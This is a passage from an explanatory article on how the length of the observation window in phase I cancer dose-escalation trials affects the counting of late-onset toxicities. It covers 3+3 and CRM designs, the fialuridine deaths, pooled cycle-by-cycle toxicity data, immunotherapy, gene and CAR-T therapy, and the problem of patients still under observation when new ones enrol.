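# Late-onset toxicity and the length of the observation window in dose-escalation trials, and the parallel with AI releases

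## What is the observation window in a dose-escalation trial?

In a dose-escalation trial, investigators give a new drug to small groups of patients at rising doses to find out how much people can tolerate. This is the usual form of a phase I trial, in which a new drug or combination of drugs is first tested in people. The investigators watch each patient for a fixed period after treatment starts, called the observation window. Usually, only serious side effects that appear within this window count towards the decision on the next dose. In cancer trials the window is commonly 28 days. A side effect that first appears after the window ends is a late-onset toxicity.

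### Patients, cohorts and cycles

Phase I cancer trials are small, and every patient gets the new treatment. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the participants as typically people in good general condition whose cancer has progressed despite standard treatment. Investigators mainly want to find a dose to use in phase II, where they test whether the drug works.

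The first patients get low doses because nobody yet knows how steeply harm rises with dose in humans. Investigators use toxicity in animals to estimate a safe starting dose, then raise it by smaller and smaller percentages. In one traditional scheme, the dose first doubles, then rises by 67%, 50% and 40%, and then by 30 to 35% at each later step. The early patients may therefore receive too little of the drug to affect their tumours. Le Tourneau and colleagues describe the design problem as minimising the number of patients who get doses too low to work while maintaining safety and rapid accrual (enrolment of new patients).

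Patients who get the same dose at the same stage of the trial form a cohort, often of three. Their treatment comes in cycles, each of which is one round of the treatment schedule, including any rest days. The length of a cycle depends on the regimen, so "the first cycle" is not a fixed number of days. A cycle lasted 28 days in *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children*, a trial of a targeted drug against brain tumours. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) re-analysed a trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil in which a cycle lasted six weeks.

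### What counts against a dose

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose, under a definition the investigators write before the trial begins. Most definitions use the US National Cancer Institute's grades, which run from 1 (mild) through 3 (severe) to 5 (death). *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (Postel-Vinay, 2015), an interview with an oncologist who has studied late toxicities, gives the traditional rule, which counts nearly every side effect of grade 3 or higher in the first cycle except hair loss and a grade 3 shortage of white blood cells without fever.

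Actual protocols are more detailed than that. In *PR-104 a bioreductive pre-prodrug combined with gemcitabine or docetaxel* the window was three weeks. A platelet count below a set limit was a DLT however briefly it lasted, other grade 4 blood toxicities had to last five days, and grade 2 nerve damage had to last a week. Definitions can also change during a trial. The vemurafenib investigators first counted every drug-related grade 3 or 4 toxicity outside the blood, then amended the protocol to exclude rash, diarrhoea and some others that settled within seven days of treatment, because the manufacturer's other trials had shown them to be manageable. Departing from the original definition is not unusual. *Definition of dose-limiting toxicity in phase I cancer clinical trials* (2011), a review of 155 trials, found 28 (18%) in which investigators counted toxicities that their original definition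 did not cover, and 13 (8%) in which they did not report as DLTs some that it did cover.

Investigators use the DLTs to work out the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). In trials that fit a statistical model, this is the dose whose probability of a DLT within the window is closest to a chosen target, often 20 to 33%. Rule-based trials use rougher definitions, which Le Tourneau and colleagues note differ by region. In the United States, the MTD is the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients have a DLT, while in Europe and Japan it is the lowest dose at which at least 33% do, so despite its name it is a dose that patients do not tolerate. The recommended dose is the same under both definitions, because European and Japanese investigators recommend the dose one level below their MTD.

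### One escalation, step by step

The commonest rule-based design is the 3+3. Three patients receive the starting dose, and the investigators wait for their results.

- If none of the three has a DLT, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
- If one has a DLT, three more patients get the same dose. If none of these has one (one in six overall), the dose goes up.
- If two or more patients out of the three or six have a DLT, the escalation stops, and the level below becomes the recommended dose.

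The whole procedure can be short. In *Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of an Innovative Chemotherapy Regimen*, which tested a five-drug combination, one of the first three patients had dose-limiting diarrhoea. Three more patients at that level had no dose-limiting toxicity, so the investigators raised the dose. At the higher level, one of the first three patients had dose-limiting diarrhoea in cycle 1, and one of three added patients had it in cycle 2. Two in six was too many, so the investigators took the lower level forward to phase II. Another patient had grade 3 diarrhoea and then withdrew her consent, but her diarrhoea did not count as dose-limiting because it lasted less than three days.

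*Continual reassessment method* (1990) introduced another way of choosing doses, now called the CRM. Before the trial, the investigators fix a target probability of a DLT and write down their best guess of the probability at each dose. They join the guesses with a curve, refit the curve to the results of all patients so far at all doses, and give the next patient or cohort the dose whose estimated probability is closest to the target. The 3+3 uses only the results at the current dose. In *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, a leukaemia trial, the guesses for five doses were 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50%, the target was 33%, and the investigators updated the curve after every three patients. The simplest curve listed in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) has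 a single adjustable number, β, and the estimated probability at a dose is the original guess raised to the power exp(β). When β is zero, the estimates equal the original guesses. If early DLTs lowered β to −0.3, for example, this curve would turn the five guesses into roughly 11, 18, 25, 44 and 60%, and the dose nearest to 33% would change from the fourth to the third.

In their basic form, both methods require a yes-or-no toxicity outcome for each patient. The outcome is still pending for a patient who is ten days into a 28-day window and well so far.

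### Why the window became one cycle

The one-cycle window dates from cytotoxic chemotherapy, the older class of cancer drugs that kill dividing cells. The bone marrow and the lining of the gut renew themselves fastest, and damage to them usually shows within days or weeks. Doctors also give these drugs for a limited period, so a single cycle was a reasonable sample of what the drug would do. There was often little more to observe, because most patients with advanced cancer do not stay in a phase I trial for long. Le Tourneau and colleagues give these short stays as the reason such trials generally capture delayed and cumulative effects poorly, whatever their design.

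Researchers then applied the convention to molecularly targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules that a tumour depends on. Patients take these drugs continuously until the tumour becomes resistant or the side effects become intolerable. Trials have largely kept the old window, even though more than half of the severe toxicities in the first large series that Postel-Vinay and her co-workers analysed came after cycle 1.

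The observation window is usually reported as having a median length of 28 days, with a range from 7 to 56. Later papers repeat this figure from the review of 155 trials already mentioned, which reported it in a 2011 conference abstract. Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues (2011) described how they found the trials in slides presented at a meeting in Paris, *Definition of dose-limiting toxicity in phase I cancer clinical trials*. They found 131 suitable trials among 2,151 references in a database search covering January 2000 to April 2010, and another 24 in the reference lists of those trials. They included only targeted drugs given alone and excluded immunotherapies and hormone treatments, so the median describes one class of drug in one decade. A separate review of targeted-drug trials by Kotecki, Penel and Awada similarly found that investigators assessed DLTs during the first 28 days in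 47 trials (89%). Follow-up for radiotherapy toxicity is longer, usually three to six months according to *Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* by Frangou, Holmes and colleagues (2017).

### The MTD belongs to its window

A DLT is by definition a toxicity that occurs within the observation window, so the MTD is meaningful only relative to that window. "20% toxicity at this dose" means that about 20% of patients have a DLT in the first 28 days, or however long the window is, and doesn't include toxicity that appears later.

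Let F(t) be the probability that a patient at a given dose has had a DLT by day t. A trial with window W estimates F(W) for each dose to find the dose where F(W) is closest to the target. A trial with a 28-day window cannot distinguish between two drugs with the same F(28), even if their later toxicity differs greatly. Suppose that both drugs cause DLTs in 20% of patients in the first 28-day cycle. One causes no DLTs after that, so the proportion of patients harmed after six cycles is still 20%. The other carries the same 20% risk in every cycle for each patient who has not yet had a DLT. If everyone stays on treatment, the proportion harmed after six cycles is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

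Lengthening the window can also change which dose is the MTD. Take three doses with DLT probabilities of 8, 20 and 35% in the first cycle, a target of 20%, and again a risk that stays constant from cycle to cycle. With a 28-day window the middle dose is the MTD. Over 84 days the three probabilities become about 22, 49 and 73%, and the MTD is now the lowest dose. The drug is the same in both cases. Because F(t) can only stay level or rise with time, a longer window can leave the MTD where it was or lower it, provided that the target stays the same. (Investigators could of course accept a higher target over a longer period.)

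In the chemotherapy trial with the late case of diarrhoea, for example, the investigators counted the DLT in cycle 2. If they had closed the window at the end of cycle 1, the higher dose level would have had one DLT in six patients and passed under the 3+3 rule.

### Window, accrual and the timing of harm

How much late toxicity complicates a trial depends on the length of the window, the interval between patients, and the distribution of times to toxicity.

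The length of the window and the interval between patients' arrivals determine how many outcomes are pending when the investigators have to choose a dose. Yin and colleagues give the example of one new patient every seven days and a window of 28 days. When the fifth patient arrives, the first has just finished, and the other three are 21, 14 and seven days in. If patients arrive at even intervals and nobody has had a DLT, the number pending at each arrival is the window divided by the interval, minus one. With the same window, a patient every 14 days would leave one pending. A window of 84 days with weekly arrivals would leave eleven, and a dose-escalation trial may enrol only two or three dozen people.

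Investigators can set the interval between patients themselves, at least at the start. The protocol in *Improving the Odds in Advanced Breast Cancer With Combination Immunotherapy* has a 30-day observation window. For the first three patients in each arm, it limits entry to one patient every six days in one arm and one every 28 days in the other two. In the faster arm, the third patient can start on day 12, while the first two are still under observation. In the slower arms, the third patient can start on day 56 at the earliest, when the first patient has completed the window and the second has two days left.

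The distribution of times to toxicity depends on the drug and the patients, and investigators mostly have to guess it when the trial starts. It determines how informative a patient is before completing the observation window. If nearly all DLTs occur in the first week of a 28-day window, a patient who is well on day 14 is almost as informative as one who has finished. If DLTs are spread evenly over the window, that patient has passed half the risk, and if they cluster in the last week, hardly any of it. TITE-CRM, the time-to-event version of the CRM, uses this reasoning to give partial weights to pending patients. The distribution also determines how much toxicity occurs after the window, where it isn't counted however slowly the trial enrolls patients.

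### Late onset and late detection

A toxicity discovered in month four may have begun late (late onset), or it may have begun earlier and investigators missed it or blamed it on something else (late detection). For example, if a drug injures the liver in week 2 but the protocol has no blood test until week 6, investigators will not detect the injury within a 28-day window, even though it occurred during that window.

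Investigators are especially likely to mistake the cause of an event when patients are already seriously ill. Under the breast cancer protocol, an event is a DLT only if the investigators suspect the treatment and judge the event unrelated to the disease. An advancing tumour can cause fatigue or abnormal liver values as easily as a drug can, so investigators may wrongly blame the disease and leave a real DLT out of the count, perhaps until enough other patients have had the same event. They can also attribute harm to the wrong dose. Some trials raise the dose within a single patient, and Le Tourneau and colleagues warn that this can mask cumulative effects or make them hard to tell from delayed ones.

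A longer window catches late-onset toxicity if patients stay in the trial long enough. It may do little for late detection, which requires investigators to time tests better and review their earlier judgements about cause.

Some cases fall between the two. Moderate diarrhoea that starts in week 2 may be bearable for one month but not for three, as Postel-Vinay notes of grade 2 side effects under continuous treatment. The symptom is noticed early but becomes dose-limiting late. The decision on the next dose depends on when the side effect meets the trial's definition of a DLT. The vemurafenib protocol made that date earlier by counting drug-related grade 2 toxicities outside the blood as DLTs once they had lasted more than seven days and were serious or unpleasant enough to justify interrupting the drug or reducing the dose.

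## How much toxicity appears after the window closes?

### Fialuridine, 1993

Between March and June 1993, fifteen people with chronic hepatitis B started taking an experimental antiviral drug, fialuridine, at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). By the end of August, five of them had died, and two others had probably survived only because of liver transplants. Investigators had not blamed the drug for any deaths in several earlier, short studies.

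In the 1993 trial, the investigators lengthened the treatment without raising the dose. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), 24 patients in the preceding study had taken the drug for 28 days with only mild, temporary side effects. The new trial used two of that study's doses, which were four to ten times lower than those in the earliest trials, but patients were to take them for 24 weeks. For the first eight weeks, side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the blood fell steeply. After the ninth week, the side effects grew worse. On 25 June, a patient who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went into hospital with a failing liver, and the investigators halted the trial the next day.

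The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug, and seven of the ten who had taken it for more than two months went on to develop liver failure. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted eight patients with serious liver or pancreatic damage in its *Response to the FDA Task Force Report on Fialuridine* (1993). The other five patients had started in June. Peltz and Glenn report no sign of toxicity in the five participants treated for less than four weeks (*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*). With a window of 28 days, or even 56, the investigators would have counted both doses as tolerated.

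Fast enrolment made the outcome worse. The first ten patients all started between 23 March and 21 April, because they had been in the earlier study and the investigators already knew them. The Institute of Medicine notes that they entered without the usual delay for observing toxicity. By the time the first patient's liver failed, the other six had already taken enough of the drug to be harmed.

Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and later research showed that it enters the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Peltz and Glenn cite evidence that human mitochondria may have a transporter for such molecules that mouse mitochondria lack, which could explain why animal tests did not reveal the danger. The drug also stayed in the body much longer than the investigators believed. They had estimated its half-life at one to four hours using an older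 method, but a more sensitive one, ready only in June 1993, gave 28 to 30 hours.

The 28-day study contained a warning. Its investigators followed patients for six months. One of them, a 59-year-old man, had his gallbladder removed after treatment ended and died four months after his last dose. Another developed numbness and tingling five months after his last dose, but he had had similar symptoms five years before, so the investigators doubted that the drug was responsible. The Institute of Medicine now regards the death as the first that was unequivocally due to fialuridine, and the nerve damage as almost certainly due to it. At the time, the investigators were uneasy enough to add nerve tests to the next protocol and tell patients verbally that the death might have been related to the drug.

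Hepatitis made the liver hard to monitor. Liver enzymes in the blood often rise when the immune system clears the virus, so the investigators took a rise as a sign of success and left it out of the rules for reducing the dose. A rule based on enzyme levels probably would not have saved anyone, because in the fatal cases the levels typically less than doubled.

Reviewers disagreed about what the investigators should have concluded. A task force of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted sponsors to assume, as a worst case, that the drug had caused every adverse event in current and former trial patients. The Institute of Medicine rejected this. It compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' diseases and found convincing statistical evidence of toxicity only in the 1993 trial, where every death came after the investigators had stopped treatment. An NIH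 panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994), while the FDA sent the investigators formal warnings about their reporting. The comparison supports the Institute of Medicine on the statistics, but it doesn't account for how unusual the 59-year-old man's illness was. His case made the investigators suspect the drug so quickly in June. Six months of follow-up had been long enough to record the toxicity but too short to identify its cause.

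### Severe toxicity by cycle

Fialuridine was an extreme case, and most late toxicity is neither fatal nor hard to explain. Researchers have pooled the records of phase I cancer trials and sorted the toxicities by treatment cycle to find out how common late toxicity is.

The first large series, *Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2011), covered every patient treated in phase I trials of targeted drugs at two cancer hospitals, the Royal Marsden in London and the Institut Gustave Roussy near Paris, between January 2005 and July 2008. Postel-Vinay counts 445 patients, 36 trials and more than 2,500 toxicities of all grades. Her group then took part in DLT-TARGETT, a larger project that the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer led, using data from drug companies and universities. *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (Postel-Vinay,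 Collette and Paoletti, 2014) reports on 54 trials with 2,084 patients who had solid tumours and took a single targeted drug. The data include every toxicity in the first six cycles that was at least possibly related to the drug.

The study counted 936 toxicities of grade 3 or higher in cycle 1 and 1,087 in later cycles, so 54% came after the usual window. The later figure covers up to five cycles, so the larger total does not mean that severe toxicity became more frequent. It averages about 217 toxicities per cycle, among a shrinking number of patients.

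These are counts of toxicities, and one patient can have several. Of all 2,084 patients, 18.6% had their first severe toxicity after cycle 1. The result is also commonly reported as a share of only the patients who had a severe toxicity, about half of whom first had it after cycle 1. Both figures can be right if about 37% of all patients had a severe toxicity at some point. Out of 100 patients, 63 would then have had none, 18 or 19 would have had their first in cycle 1, and about as many would have had their first later.

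When investigators are choosing a dose, the patients whose first toxicity comes late matter most. A patient with severe diarrhoea in cycle 1 and again in cycle 3 adds a late toxicity to the total, but the investigators had already counted that patient against the dose.

Both pooled studies depend on doctors' judgements about what caused each toxicity. A commentary in Cancer World (2017) called the DLT-TARGETT analysis sound but criticised it for not acknowledging how hard it is to separate a drug's effects from those of advanced cancer. This problem probably affects late toxicities more than early ones, because tumours tend to progress over the months and it takes little evidence to judge a toxicity "possibly related" to the drug. Some of the 1,087 later toxicities may therefore have been caused by the cancer. The fialuridine investigators made the opposite mistake, attributing the drug's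 effects to the disease, so the late total could be too high or too low.

DLT-TARGETT also found that during the window itself, cycle 1, 15% of patients received less than 75% of the planned amount of drug. Only 9.1% of those patients had a DLT as their protocol defined it, so many patients evidently could not take the planned dose even though they had no DLT. After cycle 1, 16 to 19% of patients fell below 75%. Postel-Vinay and colleagues therefore recommend setting the phase II dose using information from every cycle, including lower-grade toxicities that lead to missed or reduced doses.

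### The risk over six cycles

The 18.6% is an average over all dose levels, including the low early ones at which few patients have severe toxicity. It also counts patients who left after one cycle as free of late toxicity, although they left too early to have any. Someone about to take the recommended dose for half a year needs to know instead the probability of a severe toxicity at that dose by the end of cycle 6.

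Altzerinakou, Collette and Paoletti (2019) estimated how the risk of severe toxicity accumulates over treatment cycles in *Cumulative Toxicity in Targeted Therapies*, using data on 942 patients in 26 trials. At the maximum tolerated dose, the risk was 24.8% in the first cycle and 51.7% over six cycles. A dose that meets a 25% target in the first cycle therefore causes severe toxicity in about half of the patients who stay on it for six cycles.

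The risk falls with time. If it had stayed at 24.8% in every cycle for patients who had not yet had a severe toxicity, the cumulative figure would have been 1 − 0.752⁶, or about 82%. The actual increase from 24.8% to 51.7% corresponds to an average risk of about 8.5% in each of cycles 2 to 6, roughly a third of the risk in the first, but this was still enough to double the total. The fall in risk is what one would expect if the most susceptible patients react early, and if doctors reduce doses or interrupt treatment when milder side effects appear.

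The estimate also agrees with the claim about half of the patients. By cycle 6, 51.7% of patients had experienced a severe toxicity, and 26.9 percentage points of that, or 52%, arose after cycle 1.

The later part of the curve is much less certain than the beginning because only 7.2% of patients, about 68 of 942, reached cycle 6. One severe toxicity more or fewer among them would change the estimated risk in that cycle by at least 1.5 percentage points. It would change the six-cycle total by about half as much, since roughly half of the patients have already had a severe toxicity by then. The total therefore depends mainly on cycles 2 and 3, which include more patients.

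Selection is harder to correct for than small numbers. Researchers usually calculate cumulative risk from the risk in each cycle among patients still on treatment, which assumes that those who left would have fared like those who stayed. That assumption is doubtful in a phase I trial, because patients leave when their tumours grow or they cannot bear the side effects, and either group might have had more severe toxicity had they continued. In that case 51.7% is too low. Wrongly blaming the drug for symptoms of the cancer would make it too high. The figure is best read as a rough forecast for a patient who stays on treatment for six cycles. The proportion of trial patients who actually had a severe toxicity was presumably lower, since most left before completing six cycles.

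### Is late toxicity peculiar to targeted drugs?

Late toxicity is often seen as a problem of targeted drugs. A one-cycle window would still be long enough for chemotherapy if nearly all of its toxicity appeared in the first weeks.

In *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials of molecularly targeted and cytotoxic agents*, Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018) reviewed the records of 127 patients in 15 dose-escalation trials at Guy's Hospital in London between 2006 and 2016. Sixty-seven patients had received combinations that included chemotherapy, and 60 had received a single targeted drug. Among patients with a grade 3 toxicity, 58% of those on chemotherapy combinations and 60% of those on targeted drugs had their first one after cycle 1.

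The near-identical percentages come from only 24 patients who had a grade 3 toxicity on chemotherapy combinations and five who had one on targeted drugs, so the 60% for targeted drugs is three patients out of five. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95% for targeted drugs and from about 37 to 78% for chemotherapy combinations. With intervals this wide, the study cannot show that the two classes are alike, and its data give equally little support to its conclusion that severe toxicities start late more often with targeted drugs.

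The hospital's data show that severe toxicity on chemotherapy can start late, but they may overstate the share that does, because the hospital did not systematically record abnormal blood tests in patients who felt well. A fall in white blood cells is a typical early effect of chemotherapy and often causes no symptoms, so the missing cases would mostly be from cycle 1.

The comparison is firmer across all 912 side effects of any grade. Among patients on chemotherapy combinations, 44% of side effects came in cycles 2 to 6, compared with 49% among patients on targeted drugs. Patients on chemotherapy combinations also had more time to develop late effects, because 31% of them completed all six cycles, compared with 13% on targeted drugs. Welsh and colleagues also looked at toxicities that led doctors to interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. On targeted drugs, 13 of 22 such episodes came after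 cycle 1, compared with about six of 15 on chemotherapy combinations. That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few episodes it could easily be chance.

*Beyond the dose-limiting toxicity period* (Drilon, Eaton and colleagues, 2016) analysed skin toxicity in a much larger group, 3,517 patients with solid tumours in phase I trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2010. Some had received targeted drugs, some chemotherapy and some both. Of the 1,270 patients with a drug-related skin problem, 743 had their worst episode in cycle 1, the usual observation window, 303 in cycle 2 and 224 later still, so 41% had their worst episode after the window closed. Severe skin toxicity was rare throughout, although the proportion of patients with a grade 3 reaction rose from 1.6% at the end of cycle 1 to 2.4% by cycle 6.

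The belief that the drug classes differ is therefore partly right. Patients on targeted drugs had the most skin toxicity in the series that Drilon and colleagues studied, and continuous treatment gives harm more time to build up. But late toxicity also occurs with chemotherapy. In the five-drug trial, one patient's dose-limiting diarrhoea in cycle 2 helped to stop the escalation. Investigators testing chemotherapy cannot assume that nearly all the harm will appear in the first cycle.

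### Immunotherapy

Checkpoint inhibitors, the most widely used form of cancer immunotherapy, remove a restraint on the patient's immune cells so that they attack the tumour. These cells sometimes attack healthy organs too, and the reactions can take weeks or months to develop.

*Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of 576 patients with advanced melanoma who received the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab. The median time to onset ranged from 5.0 weeks for skin reactions to 15.1 weeks for kidney reactions. With another checkpoint inhibitor, pembrolizumab, it ranged from 1.3 months for hepatitis to 3.5 months for diarrhoea. All of these medians fall after day 28, so a 28-day window would have closed before at least half of the nivolumab skin reactions began. To include half of the kidney reactions,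 the window would have had to be almost four times as long.

These medians describe only patients who had a reaction, so they show when harm appears but not how much of it there is. The nivolumab figures also include reactions of every grade, most of which would not have been DLTs. The medians still help to explain why dose-escalation trials of checkpoint inhibitors have identified so few DLTs. In a review described by Wages and colleagues, only one of thirteen phase I trials of these drugs identified any DLTs as its protocol defined them. In most of the others, the investigators based the recommended dose on the highest dose they had given, within a range chosen in advance from measurements of the drug in the body. Late onset is unlikely to be the only reason for the lack of DLTs, because toxicity may depend little on dose for some of these drugs, but a short window would have produced the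 same result.

Some reactions appear after treatment has ended. Couey, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Delayed immune-related events (DIRE) after discontinuation of immunotherapy*, searched eleven years of publications for new immune reactions that began at least 90 days after the last dose. They chose 90 days because it was the median time that immunotherapy trials kept reporting serious adverse events after treatment. They found 21 cases and added two from their own hospital. The median delay was six months, and the longest was 28 months. More than half of the patients had received four doses or fewer.

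A plausible mechanism for late toxicity is that nivolumab can keep affecting the immune system after it has largely left the blood. Its half-life in the blood is 12 to 20 days, but a single dose occupies about 80% of its targets on immune cells for up to 90 days. More than eight months after three doses, occupancy is still 40%.

Doctors often failed to connect the late symptoms to the earlier treatment. The patient with the 28-month delay had received three doses of an experimental immunotherapy before surgery for a head and neck cancer. When he developed neurological symptoms, doctors concluded that the cancer had spread to the membranes around the brain and implanted a device to deliver drugs there. They recognised that he had neurosarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, only after he had passed through three hospital systems. Another patient developed inflammation of the bowel 23 months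 after pembrolizumab. Doctors treated it as a different disorder and removed part of the colon, then found the cause when they examined the tissue. In a third case, doctors blamed nerve damage on a newer cancer drug the patient had since started.

We can't calculate a rate from 23 case reports, because nobody knows how many treated patients they came from. The reports also cannot prove that the immunotherapy was responsible, as Couey and colleagues acknowledge. But the scarcity of reports is weak reassurance, because some trial protocols told investigators not to report adverse events that occurred more than 30 days after the last dose or after the patient had started another cancer treatment. Of the 21 published cases, Couey and colleagues could confirm only one from the report of an immunotherapy trial. Another 16 suspected cases, nearly all from trials, lacked the details needed to confirm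 when the reaction began. They also found 39 review articles that mentioned delayed reactions after treatment, but only two cited an actual case, and both cited the same one, a skin reaction 76 days after the last dose.

### Radiotherapy, gene therapy and cell therapy

Radiation injures the skin and the gut within weeks, but scarring and damage to blood vessels, nerves and other slowly renewing tissues can take months or years to cause symptoms. Even the usual three to six months of follow-up in radiotherapy trials covers only the beginning of this period.

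Darby, Ewertz, McGale and colleagues (2013) measured one such harm in *Risk of Ischemic Heart Disease in Women after Radiotherapy for Breast Cancer*. They compared 963 women in Sweden and Denmark who had suffered a heart attack or another major coronary event after radiotherapy with 1,205 who had not. The rate of these events rose by 7.4% for each gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) of average dose to the heart. The increase began within five years of treatment and continued into the third decade. Because heart disease is common in older women, no doctor could have recognised the effect from individual patients. Detecting it required a large comparison with an estimate of each woman's dose.

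Gene therapy can cause cancer when the virus that carries a new gene into a patient's cells inserts it next to a gene that controls growth. A single altered cell must then multiply, often after acquiring further mutations, before a tumour is detectable. *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* (Hacein-Bey-Abina, Garrigue, Wang and colleagues, 2008) reported that four of the nine patients successfully treated in an early trial for an inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia, 31 to 68 months after treatment.

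Developers have since moved to viruses designed to be safer, but the risk remains. *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues, 2024) followed 67 boys who had received a gene therapy, sold as Skysona, for an inherited disease that destroys the brain. Seven developed a blood cancer, between 14 and 92 months after treatment. In August 2025, almost three years after approving the therapy, the FDA restricted it to patients who have no suitable matched donor for a stem cell transplant. The untreated disease is often fatal, so the FDA was weighing a delayed risk of cancer against a much more immediate risk of death.

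In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and add a gene that makes them attack the cancer. Here too, the modified cells can occasionally become malignant. *Secondary Cancers after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, by Verdun and Marks (2024), both then at the FDA, described 22 reports of T-cell cancers. More than 27,000 doses had been given in the United States by then. In the 14 cases with adequate data, the cancer appeared between one and 19 months after treatment. In three cases, laboratories found the added gene in the cancer cells, so the therapy probably contributed to those cancers.

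Twenty-two cases in 27,000 doses is fewer than one in a thousand, although some cases will have gone unreported and patients treated recently have had little time to develop a cancer. At a rate of one in a thousand, a trial of 30 patients would have about a 3% chance of including at least one case, however long the investigators watched.

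## What can a trial do while patients are still under observation?

A longer window would capture more late toxicity, but it would also leave more patients still under observation whenever a new one arrives. The investigators can then make the new patient wait until the earlier results are complete, give the dose that the earlier patients are already taking, or raise the dose based on the results so far. Waiting slows the trial. Repeating the dose exposes more people to a level that may prove toxic or be too low to help them. Raising the dose early can put a patient on a harmful level before toxicity appears at the lower dose.

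### How many patients are pending

The number of patients pending is the length of the observation window divided by the interval between arrivals, minus one (rounded up if the division isn't exact). The table applies this to a trial of 30 patients in which a new patient is ready to start every week and no DLTs occur. It compares continuous enrollment with waiting for each cohort of three to finish observation.

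The table applies this to a trial of 30 patients, with a new patient ready to start every week and no DLTs. It compares a trial that waits for each cohort of three to finish observation with one that never stops enrolling.

| Window | Patients pending at each arrival, once the trial is under way | Length of trial if each cohort must finish | Length of trial if enrolment never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
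| 4 weeks | 3 | 60 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 11 | 140 weeks | 41 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 25 | 280 weeks | 55 weeks |

Waiting for patients to finish observation before enrolling more is tolerable with a four-week window, but with a 26-week window it stretches the trial to more than five years. Continuous enrolment keeps the trial close to one year. But when the thirtieth patient arrives, only four of the other 29 have finished the window, so the investigators would have chosen nearly every dose using incomplete results.

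Patients do not arrive on a fixed schedule. If they arrived at random, at the same average rate of one a week, a trial with a 28-day window would have four patients under observation on average, and about one in five new patients would arrive while six or more others were still under observation.

*Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity* (Liu, Yin and Yuan, 2013) describes two trials that combined drugs with radiation. In a pancreatic cancer trial, a patient arrived every two weeks on average and was observed for nine weeks, so four patients were still under observation when the next one arrived. In an oesophageal cancer trial, about three patients arrived each month and each was observed for three months, so about eight were still under observation when the next one arrived.

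Some statisticians define late-onset toxicity by this ratio. Liu and colleagues call toxicity late-onset whenever patients arrive faster than investigators can assess them. Normolle and Lawrence (2006), in *Designing dose-escalation trials with late-onset toxicities*, call toxicity delayed when they expect four or more patients to enter during one patient's observation. Under these definitions, whether a toxicity is late-onset depends on the trial as much as the drug. For example, a side effect that always appears in week 3 causes no difficulty if one patient arrives every two months, but causes serious difficulty if three arrive every week. Toxicity that first appears after the observation window closes is a separate problem.

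Trial protocols often do not state the expected accrual rate, so the ratio of accrual to observation window can be hard to work out. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree for choosing the design of a phase I cancer trial, and one of the tree's questions concerns this ratio. The paper tested five AI language models on 617 trials. When the models worked through the tree, they gave more wrong answers to that question than to all the others combined.

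### Waiting for complete results

By default, once three patients have started a dose in a 3+3 trial, the investigators stop enrolling until all three have a result. Zhou, Guo and Ji (2019), in *PoD-TPI*, note that enrolling by cohort often forces trials to suspend accrual, and that these suspensions are worse with immunotherapy because its toxicity can take so long to appear. Normolle and Lawrence describe the same stopping and starting in trials of chemotherapy with radiation.

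People with advanced cancer often cannot wait for a trial to reopen. If one patient arrives each week and each is observed for 28 days, the first cohort in a 3+3 design starts treatment on days 0, 7 and 14 and finishes observation on day 42. Patients who arrive on days 21, 28 and 35 find the trial closed, and may join another trial or have treatment elsewhere.

Patients who leave early lengthen the wait. If a patient's cancer progresses in week 3, for example, investigators may be unable to judge whether the dose was tolerable, so they classify the patient as inevaluable and find a replacement, who needs a new observation window. In *Model of a Queuing Approach for Patient Accrual* (2020), Frankel, Chung and colleagues reviewed 14 trials run by a group of Californian cancer centres and found that 75 of 375 patients (20%) were inevaluable. The reasons included rapid disease progression, changes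 in insurance and, in one case, a reaction to a poisonous bug bite.

Frankel and colleagues then simulated a typical trial with a 28-day window, a candidate every ten days on average and the same 20% of patients inevaluable. With the 3+3 design, the trial took an average of 19.5 months, which fell to 16.5 months when only 3.6% of patients were inevaluable. They also modelled a real trial in which the experimental treatment began only in the second cycle, so patients held their places for longer and two-thirds became inevaluable. That trial took an average of 34.2 months.

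A trial of cisplatin, gemcitabine and radiation in pancreatic cancer had a nine-week observation window, but its design allowed the investigators to use incomplete results. It treated 19 patients in about 75 weeks. Yin and colleagues estimated that a design requiring complete follow-up would have taken 162 weeks. That is exactly 18 nine-week windows, which suggests that they assumed patients would be treated one at a time. Cohorts of three would have taken less time, so the trial probably saved less time compared with a 3+3 design than the estimate implies.

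### Two ways to miscount pending patients

If the investigators decide not to wait, they need some way to count the pending patients. Leaving these patients out makes a dose look more toxic than it is, while counting them as safe makes it look less toxic.

The first error arises because investigators learn of a DLT on the day it happens, but can only record a patient as safe at the end of the window. Suppose two patients start a 28-day window on the same day, and only one has a DLT, on day 10. Until day 28, the investigators know only that patient's result. If they use only known results during that time, they count one DLT in one patient.

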